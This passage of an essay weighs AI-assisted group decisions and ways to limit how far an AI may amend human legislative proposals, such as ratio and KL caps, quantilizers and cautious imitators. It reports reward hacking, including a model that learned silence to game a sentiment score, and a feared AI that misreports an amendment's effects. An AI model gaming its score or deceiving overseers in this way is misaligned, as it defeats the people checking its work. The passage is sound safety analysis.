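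If this reading is right, the Habermas Machine reverses the order. People who accept each other as equals and agree to be persuaded by reasons can debate well and still disagree. A system that scores statements by how many people will endorse them counts any remaining disagreement as a shortfall. It may also reward ambiguous wording, like the Brexit sentence that Labour's delegates agreed on in 2018.

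Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Their example is a text in which the group agrees on one point and differs on another. Such a text could set the agenda for a later vote. The developers also warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups could produce short, bland statements. If more people like a vague sentence than an honest account of their disagreement, nothing in the voting procedure favors the honest account, so the people running the procedure would have to ask for it.

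The objection has practical consequences for a legislature. Legislators can pass a housing law by 51 votes to 49 without agreeing about housing, and those who voted against it can say exactly what they opposed. If an AI rewrote the bill until 90 of them accepted it, the changes might improve the law or remove the provisions that made it worth passing, and no one could tell which from the vote count alone.

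## Who writes the candidates: comparing AI-assisted group decisions

The Habermas Machine writes every statement that its users vote on. Some other systems only rank what participants wrote, and others merge human texts. In one, AI agents write even the participants' opinions.

### Ranking what people wrote

Polis is an online platform that Taiwan and Australia, among others, have used in making national policy. Participants submit short statements on a policy question and vote on one another's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with high approval in every group. Remesh, which the United Nations has used in peacebuilding, ranks statements in a similar way, according to Chooi and colleagues.

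Suppose 80 tenants and 20 landlords discuss housing. 72 tenants and two landlords approve of a rent freeze, and 48 tenants and 12 landlords approve of a plan for faster repairs. The freeze wins a simple count by 74 to 60. But only 10 percent of landlords approve of it, while 60 percent of each group approve of the repair plan. Ranking statements by their lowest approval in any group puts the repair plan first.

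This method only selects among submitted statements, so the result can be no better than the best of them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters could choose only to stay or leave, even if more of them would have supported something in between. Ranking by group also protects only the groups that the software finds, so a minority scattered across several of them may have no influence on the result.

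### Community Notes: when AIs may submit too

Community Notes, the fact-checking program of the social network X, also began with people doing all the writing. Since 2021 users have proposed short notes that correct posts or add context, and other users have rated them. X displays a note only if users who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

To measure this, the software treats each rating as the sum of four parts: an overall average, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, and the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's slant. Suppose the average is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. If everyone on the left rates a note 1 and everyone on the right rates it 0, a slant of −0.5 explains all the ratings, so the note's helpfulness score is 0. If both sides rate it 1, its slant is 0 and its helpfulness score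 is 0.5.

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes in September 2025. The Community Notes team describes the program in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). An AI writer must first pass automated quality checks. Its daily quota then depends on its hit rate, the share of its notes that raters approve minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

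AI writers produced 7.4 percent of all Community Notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026, according to R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026). The news site Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 percent of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, and worried that power was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But the largest AI writer belongs to X's own team, and in June it wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of displayed ones.

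People still decide which notes appear, and unlike the Habermas Machine's users, they can reject every option. But on 42 percent of the posts that received a displayed note, no person had proposed one. Miller and colleagues infer that contributors saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another. Some contributors may have been slower, since X's writer proposed its note first on 60 percent of the posts where someone else also proposed one.

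The team also describes AI notes as an addition to human ones, but its figures suggest some replacement. The number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived, so for every 100 before, there were 186. If X's writer still produced 52 percent of them, everyone else produced about 89. (This is a rough estimate, because the 52 percent comes from June and the 86 percent from September.)

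Raters seem to judge AI notes favorably. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically moderate raters scored the AI's notes about 0.1 higher. The advantage was smaller among right-leaning raters. Yet X displayed 13 percent of the AI's notes, compared with 18 percent of the human ones. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. R Street found that X displayed AI notes at more than twice the rate of human notes, but it compared all notes on the platform, including human notes on posts that few people cared about.

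However, X's AI writer selects notes for high ratings, which do not guarantee accuracy. It drafts up to six notes for a post, filters out those that raters seem unlikely to approve, and deletes published notes that get poor early ratings. An election researcher who built another AI writer reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that raters may not approve even an accurate, neutral correction.

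A legislature that limits an AI to submitted bills should therefore also consider who may submit them. The quantilizer's guarantee compares the AI's choices with what people would propose. If other AIs wrote four of the ten housing bills, the AI could choose one of those unaltered, and the guarantee would no longer compare its choices with human proposals.

### Supernotes: merging human notes

AI can also merge people's notes rather than write competing ones. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that about nine in ten posts with proposed notes never have one displayed. Some notes are one-sided, and others contain only part of the context. When a post announced that President Biden would cancel medical debt if reelected, one note said he had no authority to do so, and another said his administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The merged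 note included both points, joined by "However".

For each post, a language model wrote 100 candidates from different subsets of the human notes. A second model, trained on past ratings, predicted how a random jury of users would rate each candidate, and the Community Notes formula combined the predictions into a score. Software threw out candidates that expressed opinions, were too long or contained a link not in the human notes. The highest-scoring remaining candidate became the Supernote.

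Forty-two people compared Supernotes with the best human notes on 100 posts without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2 percent of the time and rated it 0.76 on average, compared with 0.58 for the human note. In a follow-up, 20 people preferred Supernotes to randomly chosen AI candidates 61.5 percent of the time, so some of the advantage came from choosing well among the AI candidates.

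The test favored the AI, though. The 75 percent figure covers only posts where no human note had succeeded and where the scoring model had already rated the Supernote above both the best human note and the threshold for display.

The ban on new links restricts the AI's evidence but not its wording, and software can easily enforce it. About 8 percent of candidates failed the link check, mostly because the model had cut a link short and occasionally because it had invented one. But the ban does not control how the AI uses the evidence. For example, the AI's "However" presents the credit-report plan as a partial answer to Biden's lack of authority, a connection that neither note had made.

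### Generative social choice: a statement for every sizable group

All these systems look for a single text that most people can accept. Fish and colleagues instead have an AI write a slate of several statements, which may contradict one another. With 100 participants and five statements, each statement represents 20 people.

The AI first looks for a statement that 20 of the 100 people would all rate highly. It assigns that statement to the 20 who would like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80. To do this, it must be able to write a statement for a group and predict how a person would rate a statement they have never seen.

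If the AI did both perfectly, no group of 20 could find any possible statement that all of them would rate at, say, 5 or higher while all of them rated their assigned statements below 5. If such a group existed, with X as its preferred statement, all 20 members would still have been available at the start of the first round in which the AI set one of them aside. The AI could therefore have chosen X, which all 20 would rate at least 5. Because it always chooses the statement with the highest rating from the least satisfied of its 20 supporters, everyone it set aside in that round must have rated their statement at least 5. That includes the group's member, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rated their assigned statement below 5.

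Real models make mistakes, so Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. One hundred US residents gave their opinions, and another hundred rated the resulting slate. Of the raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and the average rating was 5.31 on a scale from 0 to 6. A slate from a single prompt did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and an average of 5.15. The researchers also checked each slate for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other one. The largest such group had five members for the method's slate and nine for the single prompt's, both well short of the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

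A sequel to *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), divides the slate's words among participants, instead of its statements. With 80 people and 160 words, each person controls two words, so a group of 20 controls 40. This prevents a slate from giving equal space to a view held by nine people and a view held by one. On 41 people's suggestions from a Polis discussion about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, the new system's slate averaged 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 for a slate from a single prompt.

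An AI supplied these ratings, and another result in the paper gives reason to doubt them. On reviews of an obesity drug, the system scored 3.39, a single prompt containing all the reviews scored 2.75, and a model given only the topic and word limit scored 3.15. If a model can score that well without anyone's opinions, the ratings are a weak test of whether a slate represents this particular group's views.

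Blair and Larson instead build fairness into the writing of a single statement. A base model proposes a few possible next words, models of the individual participants score them, and a search looks for the text that scores highest with its least satisfied participant. The search can use only words that the base model proposes.

For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues would check the AI's slate by having participants vote on one another's statements alongside it. If a participant's statement served a large enough group better than the slate did, the organizers would reject the slate and could choose from the human statements instead. A legislature could similarly treat its ten human bills as a fallback for an AI-merged law. This check would protect groups whose views the AI had misjudged, but it would not prevent harms that voters fail to notice, such as automatic approval of unread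 building applications.

### Habermolt: ten ways to produce one statement

On Habermolt, a public website described in *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), people leave both the writing and the voting to AI. Each user has an AI agent that interviews them and keeps notes on their views. The agent can then join debates without asking the user. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site uses the Schulze rule to pick a winner, and the winner can change whenever an agent adds a statement or revises a ranking.

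Low and colleagues used ten debates to compare ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored the results. To measure how representative a statement was, the judge read each user's profile and opinion and chose between that statement and a baseline, which an AI had written from a single prompt asking for the majority's position. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two texts swapped places. A score of 0.62 means the statement won 62 percent of these comparisons, and the baseline scores 0.50 by definition. The judges also rated how usable each statement was for making policy, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for text that reads like legislation.

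In the table, the OpenAI judge's score comes first. Bradley–Terry estimates each statement's strength from how often it ranks above the others.

| Who writes | Who chooses | Representative | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI, asked for the majority's position (baseline) | Nobody | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| One AI, asked for specifics | Nobody | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| One AI, asked for a strongly held position | Nobody | 0.42 / 0.71 | 1.7 / 1.1 |
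| Users' agents, over weeks | Agents, by the Schulze rule | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Users' agents, over weeks | Agents, by Bradley–Terry | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One AI, 15 varied candidates | Agents, by Bradley–Terry | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One AI, 15 strong positions | Agents, by Bradley–Terry | 0.14 / 0.23 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents, each starting from its user's view | Agents, by Bradley–Terry | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |
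| Agents, each starting from its user's view | An AI picks the most acceptable of the agents' top three | 0.23 / 0.42 | 1.9 / 1.3 |
| Agents, each starting from its user's view | An AI picks the easiest to disagree with | 0.13 / 0.11 | 1.9 / 1.2 |

Both judges found Habermolt's own method the most representative. Replacing its Schulze voting rule with Bradley–Terry lowered the scores only slightly. When one AI wrote 15 varied candidates and the agents ranked them, the scores fell to 0.24 and 0.36. Those candidates suited the agents badly, and voting on them did not make up for that.

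The instructions given to the AIs may explain more of the difference in results than whether the candidates came from a central AI or from agents representing individual users. Agents also wrote the candidates in the last three rows, and those did just as badly as the central AI's. Habermolt normally asks its agents to find common ground. In the last three methods, the researchers told each agent to start from its own user's concerns, and they told the central AI to write proposals that would appeal to different coalitions. The baseline's central AI, which was asked for the majority's position, beat all five of these methods.

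Habermolt's agents also wrote and ranked their statements over weeks, while the rival methods had a single round. The comparison covered only ten debates. People's AI agents did the writing and voting, and they may do both differently from people. No user judged any of the statements.

### Why agreement and usefulness pull apart

The single prompt asking for specifics produced the most usable text, scoring 3.9 and 2.9. Habermolt's own method scored only 2.2 and 1.5. On the judges' scale, scores that low mean the text names a kind of action but doesn't settle who must do it or how anyone would enforce it.

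Low and colleagues explain that a statement acceptable to everyone has to stay close to what they already agree on, and that naming an actor, a method or a deadline gives someone a reason to object. Most people in a housing debate might agree that rents should be fair. Fewer would agree to cap rent increases at the rate of inflation, and fewer still to a cap that a new tribunal enforces from January. If each added detail independently keeps 80 percent of supporters, five details leave about 33 percent.

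The evidence for this conflict is weaker than the argument for it. The OpenAI judge rated the specific text far less representative than the baseline, at 0.26, but the Anthropic judge rated it far more representative, at 0.87, close to Habermolt's 0.93. If the Anthropic judge is right, a group could get a much more usable text with a small loss of agreement, but only the users could settle which judge is right.

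Low and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, with one AI rewriting the winning statement to make it more specific. In a legislature, the most important choices would then come after the vote. If members approved "fair rents" and an AI then added the cap, the tribunal and the date, the AI would have written the parts of the law that do the most good or harm. A second vote on the rewritten text would guard against this, but it would bring back the disagreement that the vague wording avoided.

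### Eight of 91 users

Habermolt relies on its users to correct their agents. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has done, and a weekly email shows each user the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one.

The other 83 may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The agents seem to have needed checking. When they joined debates on their own, their opinions resembled one another more than opinions written after an interview on the topic (an average similarity of 0.745 compared with 0.649, though only 33 opinions followed an interview). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes on their users did not write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's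 tendencies were replacing the information the agents had about people.

Users who did complain mostly wanted their agents to soften overstated claims, add missing positions or use simpler language. Some of these corrections didn't work. One user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up. Even a successful correction changes only what the agent does next, so the user has to find and fix similar opinions in earlier debates one by one.

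Habermolt counts an agent's opinion unless the user objects. This is a much weaker form of consent than the one that worked for Labour's delegates in 2018, who stayed until midnight to argue over a sentence. Community Notes has the opposite default. A note needs about ten ratings before X will display it, so a note that nobody looks at stays hidden.

If a legislature relied on sponsors to approve an AI's merged housing bill, it could count silence as refusal, as Community Notes does. It would lose some good bills because people's attention is limited. Of the notes on X still undecided in June 2026, 54 percent had fewer than ten ratings. Sponsors who received a new AI draft every day might also start signing without reading.

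## Limits on how much an AI may change a proposal

Asking people to approve every change works only as long as they read what they sign. A legislature could instead let the AI amend bills by itself up to a measured limit, such as ten words in a bill of 5,000. How much that limit restricts the AI depends on how well a word count measures change. The legislature could also count provisions, or limit changes in probability or in a law's effects.

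### Counting words

The word-level edit distance between "The office shall inspect each building" and "The office may inspect each new building" is two (one replacement and one insertion).

Political scientists track how bills change by counting the edits between versions. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (Hermansson and Cross, 2016) tested a program called DocuToads, which compares versions word by word, on twenty European Union laws in which earlier researchers had identified 525 substantive amendments by hand. The program's counts accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the hand counts. DocuToads treats moving a passage as a single edit, while the standard method counts it as a deletion plus an insertion. As a result, the standard method found 1,768 edits between two versions of an education law, and DocuToads found 396.

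Edit distance is therefore a decent measure of how much legislators have changed a bill, but it is much worse at showing how much harm a small change can do. Hermansson and Cross examined the 100 articles on which the program and the human coders disagreed most. In 31 of them, the coders had counted a small wording change as an amendment. Hermansson and Cross warn that negations and altered numbers can change a text's meaning with very few edits. The legislators in their data had no reason to limit how many words they changed, whereas an AI working under a limit would look for the edits that achieve the most per word.

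| Original | Amended | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The office shall inspect new buildings | The office may inspect new buildings | Inspection becomes optional |
| Grants cover flats and houses built before 1950 | Grants cover flats, and houses built before 1950 | Flats of any age qualify |
| The rent cap ends in 2027 | The rent cap ends in 2097 | The cap lasts 70 years longer |

These amendments change one word, one comma and one digit, so any size limit that allows amendment would allow them. The Wisconsin governor turned two years into 402 with a few deletions. The legislature could forbid the AI to touch numbers, punctuation and words such as "not" and "shall", but the AI could still insert "large" into the definition of "building" and so change every provision that uses the term. The size limit would also block a harmless amendment that takes 200 words to explain a procedure.

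### Three swaps per bill

Counting provisions avoids some of these problems, because each provision keeps the wording its sponsors gave it. Suppose the AI may start from any of the ten housing bills and replace up to three of that bill's twenty provisions with other bills' versions. For each starting bill, there is one way to make no swaps, and there are 20 × 9 = 180 ways to make one, 190 × 81 = 15,390 ways to make two and 1,140 × 729 = 831,060 ways to make three. That makes 846,631 possible laws per starting bill and 8,466,310 in total, or about 23 bits, compared with about 66 bits for unlimited mixing.

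The limit also keeps most of each bill together. After three swaps, 17 provisions come from one bill, and they form 136 of the law's 190 pairs. At most 54 pairs are new, compared with an average of 171 when the AI draws every provision from a random bill. At twenty minutes a pair, one person could check the 54 new ones in 18 hours. Checking the new combinations of three provisions, of which there can be up to 460, would take longer, but a small team could still do it in a week.

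This is an advantage over free mixing, where nobody could check much of the result. But the limit restricts only how many interactions are untried, not how bad any of them may be. The AI needs only one swap to combine bill 6's staff cut with bill 2's automatic approvals. Any two provisions from different bills can end up together after one swap, so a stricter limit would not rule out any dangerous pair unless it banned swaps altogether. The three-swap limit is useful mainly if someone then does the 18 hours of checking.

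### Averages and caps

The quantilizer's probability-ratio cap ignores wording and limits how much likelier the AI may make any policy than people would. Developers of language models use related limits in training. They call the permitted range of change a trust region, and they often measure it by KL divergence, which averages the change over everything the AI might choose. If D(a) is the base probability of option a and Q(a) is its probability under the AI, then

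KL = Σ Q(a) · ln(Q(a)/D(a)).

The total is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the AI chooses exactly as people do, because every logarithm is then zero. If people are equally likely to choose any of ten bills and the AI always picks the same one, the total is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

A limit on the average change can still allow a very large change in a rare outcome. Suppose people would propose a disastrous law one time in a million, and the AI raises this to 9.5 percent while scaling down everything else in proportion. The disastrous law adds 0.095 × ln(95,000), or 1.09 nats, to the average, and the other options add 0.905 × ln(0.905), or −0.09. The total is about 1 nat, so a limit of 1 nat would allow the law to become about 95,000 times likelier. A cap of e, about 2.72, on the ratio of new to old probability would keep the law's probability below three in a million.

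The ratio cap is the stricter of the two limits. If no ratio exceeds e, no logarithm in the sum exceeds 1, so their average, the KL divergence, cannot exceed 1 either. But a limit on the KL divergence can still allow very large individual ratios. A KL limit of 2.3 nats, just enough to let the AI pick one of ten bills, would allow the probability of the same disaster to reach 20 percent, while a ratio cap of ten would keep it to at most one in 100,000.

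A KL limit is weakest when the AI's score contains rare but enormous errors, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose the score overrates one proposal in a million by a million points, and one in a trillion by a trillion points. Choosing the first kind 1 percent of the time raises the average score by 10,000 points and uses 0.08 nats of the limit. Choosing the second kind 0.1 percent of the time raises it by a billion points and uses only 0.02 nats. The AI therefore gains more by choosing overrated proposals less often but with much larger errors. Capping the score prevents this.

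Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the most common training method limits the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this limit blocks useful learning. If a rare token goes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the ratio is 100 and the method stops the change, although very little probability has moved. A common token that falls from 99 to 80 percent moves far more probability, but the method can allow the change because the ratio is 0.81. The paper replaces the ratio with a measure of the total shift in probability and reports faster, more stable training.

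The argument does not apply to a legislature. It concerns stable training, for which a rare token hardly matters. If the rare option is a disastrous law, the same hundredfold rise in its probability multiplies its expected harm by 100. The second example is also less of a problem for a cap that covers every option. When the common token falls to 80 percent, the others together rise from 1 percent to 20, so at least one of them becomes at least twenty times likelier. The usual training method misses this because it checks only the tokens that the model produced.

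### Staying close to an imitation of people

Like the quantilizer's guarantee, all these limits are only as good as the base distribution. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) similarly shows that, in AI training, staying close to a reference model keeps cheating rare only if the reference model rarely cheats.

Nobody can write down the probability that people would propose each possible law, so in practice the base would probably be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, proved that staying close to such an imitation does not ensure staying close to people. Even a good imitator must assign some probability to things people would never do, because it has too little data to rule them out. An AI trained to get a high score can seek out exactly those things.

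The proof considers an ideal imitator that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of human behavior and favors short ones. For any program that predicts legislators well, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until some simple event first happens, such as the first bill with a five-digit number, and then predicts whatever gets the highest score. Until the event, no evidence can distinguish the two. If describing the event and the switch takes 30 extra bits, the second program keeps at least 2^-30 of the first one's weight, about one part in a billion. After the event, the AI can therefore pursue its score with a total KL divergence from the imitator of about 30 bits, or 21 nats, however long it continues.

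More training data hardly helps. The imitator learns what people do after more kinds of events, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. A ratio cap over the AI's whole future behavior would work better, since ten times one in a billion is still tiny. But it would still let the AI multiply the imitator's probabilities, including those for things people would never do.

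This ideal imitator is impossible to build, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They had it continue a conversation between a teacher and a student, then trained a copy to play the teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The copy had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it learned to say nothing only part of the time.

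Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because once a conversation has gone silent, the original model also assigns a high probability to continued silence. A limit of 10 nats is loose enough for training to make a behavior certain even if the original model would produce it in only one of 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher stayed within 10 nats of the original model's imitation of people but was further than that from people's actual behavior. Silence was no less common when conversations were made longer without raising the limit, so a low average KL divergence per word does not rule out this behavior.

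An AI judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of the trained teachers 85 percent of the time at 10 nats and 89 percent at 20. The experiment supports the theory's claim that simple behavior takes few nats to reach. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test the claim that the highest-scoring plans are themselves simple.

Their remedy is a cautious imitator that gives each option the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the people it imitates. Suppose four plausible models of the legislature put the chance of a certain clause at 3, 1, 0.2 and 0 percent. An ordinary imitator that weights them equally would give the clause about 1 percent, while the cautious one gives it zero. The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. As long as one of the plausible models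 is correct, it never makes an option likelier than people would, so a KL limit around it is at least as strict as one around people themselves.

Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently, and it would have to keep asking for help, though less often over time. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) reaches a similar guarantee in a different way. Its agent normally earns rewards between 0 and 1 but is designed to treat a huge loss as possible. The agent learns not to expect the loss in familiar situations, but it cannot rule the loss out in new ones, so it hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that if the imagined loss is large enough, the agent is never the first to cause a given kind of simple event.

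Under that rule, the AI would leave an untried pair of provisions to people if a short enough description could identify the pair. The rule also blocks good actions that have never been tried, because the agent can't tell them from bad ones. The agent might be unable to produce a law better than any its mentors could write. It is also impossible to compute exactly, and it might build a successor that lacks the restriction.

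### How large the limit should be

Even with a good base, someone has to decide how far the AI may depart from it. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) lets the user set an acceptable level of risk and calculates the ratio cap from data. The method starts with a policy known to be safe and a record of which of its past actions broke a rule. It estimates a new policy's risk by giving each recorded action more weight if the new policy would take it more often. If 2 percent of past laws failed an audit and the new policy made every such law twice as likely, the estimate would be 4 percent. The method tries larger and larger caps and stops before a cautious version of this estimate exceeds the user's level.

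In one test, a small language model designed sequences for an artificial problem modeled on biological molecules. Without the method, more than 80 percent of its designs soon broke the problem's rules. The model did slightly better with a moderate cap than with no cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

A legislature would find it easier to set a limit such as "no more than 5 percent of laws may fail an audit" than to choose a number of nats. But the guarantee covers average risk, not the risk of a particular law. It also covers only harm that has been measured, so it would miss flood damage that no audit had recorded, whereas the quantilizer's bound applies even to harms that nobody has noticed.

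There may also be no limit that works well. If people's proposals are poor, a tight limit keeps the AI's laws poor, and a loose one lets it exploit mistakes in its score, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out about AI training in general. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) looked for a middle setting in tasks where the best behavior was far from the reference. Often, any limit strong enough to stop the cheating also stopped the improvement. The legislature in the housing example turned to amendment because all ten bills were weak, so it may be in this position.

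### Small changes that add up

A limit on how much an AI may change a proposal in each round does not limit the total change. An AI allowed to swap three provisions a round could replace all twenty provisions of a bill in seven rounds without ever breaking the limit.

When an AI chooses repeatedly under a ratio cap, the permitted increases in probability multiply, as they do with a quantilizer. In *SPoRt*, Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025) start from a policy with a known chance of breaking a safety rule and let a new policy make each action at most α times as likely. If the original chance is one in 1,000 and α is 1.1, their upper bound on the new policy's chance reaches about 12 percent after fifty steps. They note that the true risk may be far lower, but the guarantee soon becomes very weak.

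With KL penalties, the drift comes from resetting the reference. Training with a penalty of strength β ideally multiplies each option's probability by exp(score/β) and then rescales. If the developers use the result as the new reference and train again, they multiply by the same factor again. After k rounds the factor is exp(k × score/β), the same as one round with penalty strength β/k, so ten rounds weaken the penalty tenfold.

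*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this calculation. In its experiments, models trained with resets surprisingly did better on the true goal than models trained in a single run. So drift is not always harmful, although a legislature could not count on that result.

Measuring every version against the sponsors' original text keeps the AI's version within three provisions of that text, however many rounds of changes the AI makes. Prinster and colleagues similarly compare each new policy with the first safe one, not the latest.

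The original proposal is harder to identify once an amended bill becomes law. If next year's sponsors copy the law into a new bill, the AI's three swaps become part of a human proposal, and the AI can make three more. The legislature could record which provisions the AI chose and keep counting them toward the limit until people have deliberately reconsidered them.

A model that imitates legislators could drift in the same way if its training data came to include laws the AI had amended. A reader of *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested deliberately feeding an AI's best outputs back into its training to gradually raise its baseline for ordinary work. The author replied that gradual change was not very reassuring, because a smooth path might lead from an average person to a very dangerous system.

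### Near-copies

Near-copies can defeat the proportional veto core, and they can also shift the base distribution while the AI stays within its limit. Suppose the AI picks at random from the better half of ten bills, so no bill has more than a one-in-five chance. If the sponsors of bill 1 add twenty near-copies, and all the versions of bill 1 score highest, they fill all fifteen places in the better half and one of them is certain to win. If each version does 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other nine bills do none, the average harm of a proposal also rises from 100 units to 700.

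Merging exact duplicates would not stop this, because the sponsors can alter a few words in each copy. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) handles near-copies by weighting each option by the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other option on the list. Suppose rent caps can range from 0 to 10 percent, and two bills propose 2 and 8. Each is the closer bill for half of the range, so each gets a weight of 50 percent. If someone adds a near-copy at 8.1, the bill at 2 keeps its 50 percent, and the bills at 8 and 8.1 split the other 50, getting 30.5 and 19.5 percent.

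The weights within the pair are less sensible. If the copy proposes 7.9 instead of 8.1, the weight of the bill at 8 drops from 30.5 percent to 20.5 percent. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) criticizes the method for such large jumps after small changes. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) examines an alternative that draws a region of fixed size around each option and makes options share weight where their regions overlap.

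All these methods need a measure of how similar two bills are, and edit distance would be a poor one. Two bills that differ only by the word "not" would count as near-copies and share one weight, though they are opposites. A copy that an AI had completely reworded would count as an independent proposal. A simpler rule would give each group of sponsors one-tenth of the total weight, however many bills it submitted. Sponsors could evade this rule only by persuading other members to sponsor the copies, which is harder than producing the text.

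### Measuring effects

People care about what a law does, which a count of changed words or provisions doesn't measure. The legislature could instead require the amended law's effects to stay close to those of the original bill. Under such a rule, changing "shall" to "may" could count as a large amendment, while reordering fifty pages would not count as an amendment.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used simulations to compare limiting the change in a program's actions with limiting the change in the situations it leads to. In one simulation, a program gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and its score puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A program that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the original in its actions, but the patients' blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. The researchers therefore tried limiting the change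 in situations instead.

The table shows how well each program served the true goal. Figures closer to zero are better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Program | Traffic | Pandemic rules | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safe program | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the flawed score, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Best limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
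| Best limit on situations reached | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Limiting the program's actions and limiting the situations it reached both prevented the worst results. In the pandemic simulation, where the program set lockdown rules, and in the insulin simulation, limiting actions barely improved on the original program. Limiting the situations reached did better in all three simulations, though in the pandemic simulation it achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. These are best cases, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each limit at the strength that best served the true goal. A legislature that doesn't know a law's hidden costs could not choose the strength of its limit this way.

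They also recommend replacing KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratios themselves instead of their logarithms and so penalizes large increases much more. If the budget is just large enough to allow everything that a ratio cap of e allows, the probability of the one-in-a-million disaster can rise to about 0.13 percent. That is far less than the 9.5 percent under KL, but still about 500 times what the cap allows.

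A simulator can run a program thousands of times and record what happens, but someone has to predict the effects of a housing law. The AI is the obvious candidate because it already forecasts those effects to rank the bills. Whether to trust its forecasts depends on why the legislature restricted it. If the only worry is that its score leaves things out, the AI could still honestly forecast flooding, traffic and evictions, even though the score counts only homes and rents. But if the legislature fears that the AI may deceive people, the AI could falsely report that a dangerous amendment changes very little.

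Human experts would be more independent but slower, and they may disagree. Hermansson and Cross quote political scientists who counted amended articles because they thought any measure based on their own view of policy impact was "bound to be highly unreliable". The legislature could also ask several AI systems and use the largest change that any of them predicts, much as the cautious imitator uses the lowest probability. That would protect against one dishonest forecaster, but not against an effect that all of them leave out. If none of them accounts for what happens when an understaffed office runs out of time, they will all report that adding bill 6's staff cut to bill 2 saves some money and changes little else.

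A limit on effects would also count improvements as change. If the original bill would lead to 10,000 new homes, a version that leads to 20,000 is further from it than one that leads to 5,000. The legislature could exempt the bill's stated purpose, letting the number of homes rise while requiring flood risk, evictions and public spending to stay close to the original forecast. It would then have to list the effects to limit, and an effect missing from the AI's score could easily be missing from that list too.

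## Where the line could be drawn: seven rules compared

A legislature that lets an AI work on the ten housing bills needs a rule that the AI can follow and outsiders can enforce. The institutions and limits described so far suggest seven such rules, listed here from strictest-sounding to loosest-sounding.

1. Whole bills: the AI picks one bill and changes nothing.
2. Corrections: it may also fix errors, as long as the bill's legal effect stays the same.
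3. Settlements: where two bills differ, it may choose a value between theirs, as US conference committees do.
4. Existing words: it may cut and join text but add no words, as with Wisconsin's partial veto and Labour's composite motions.
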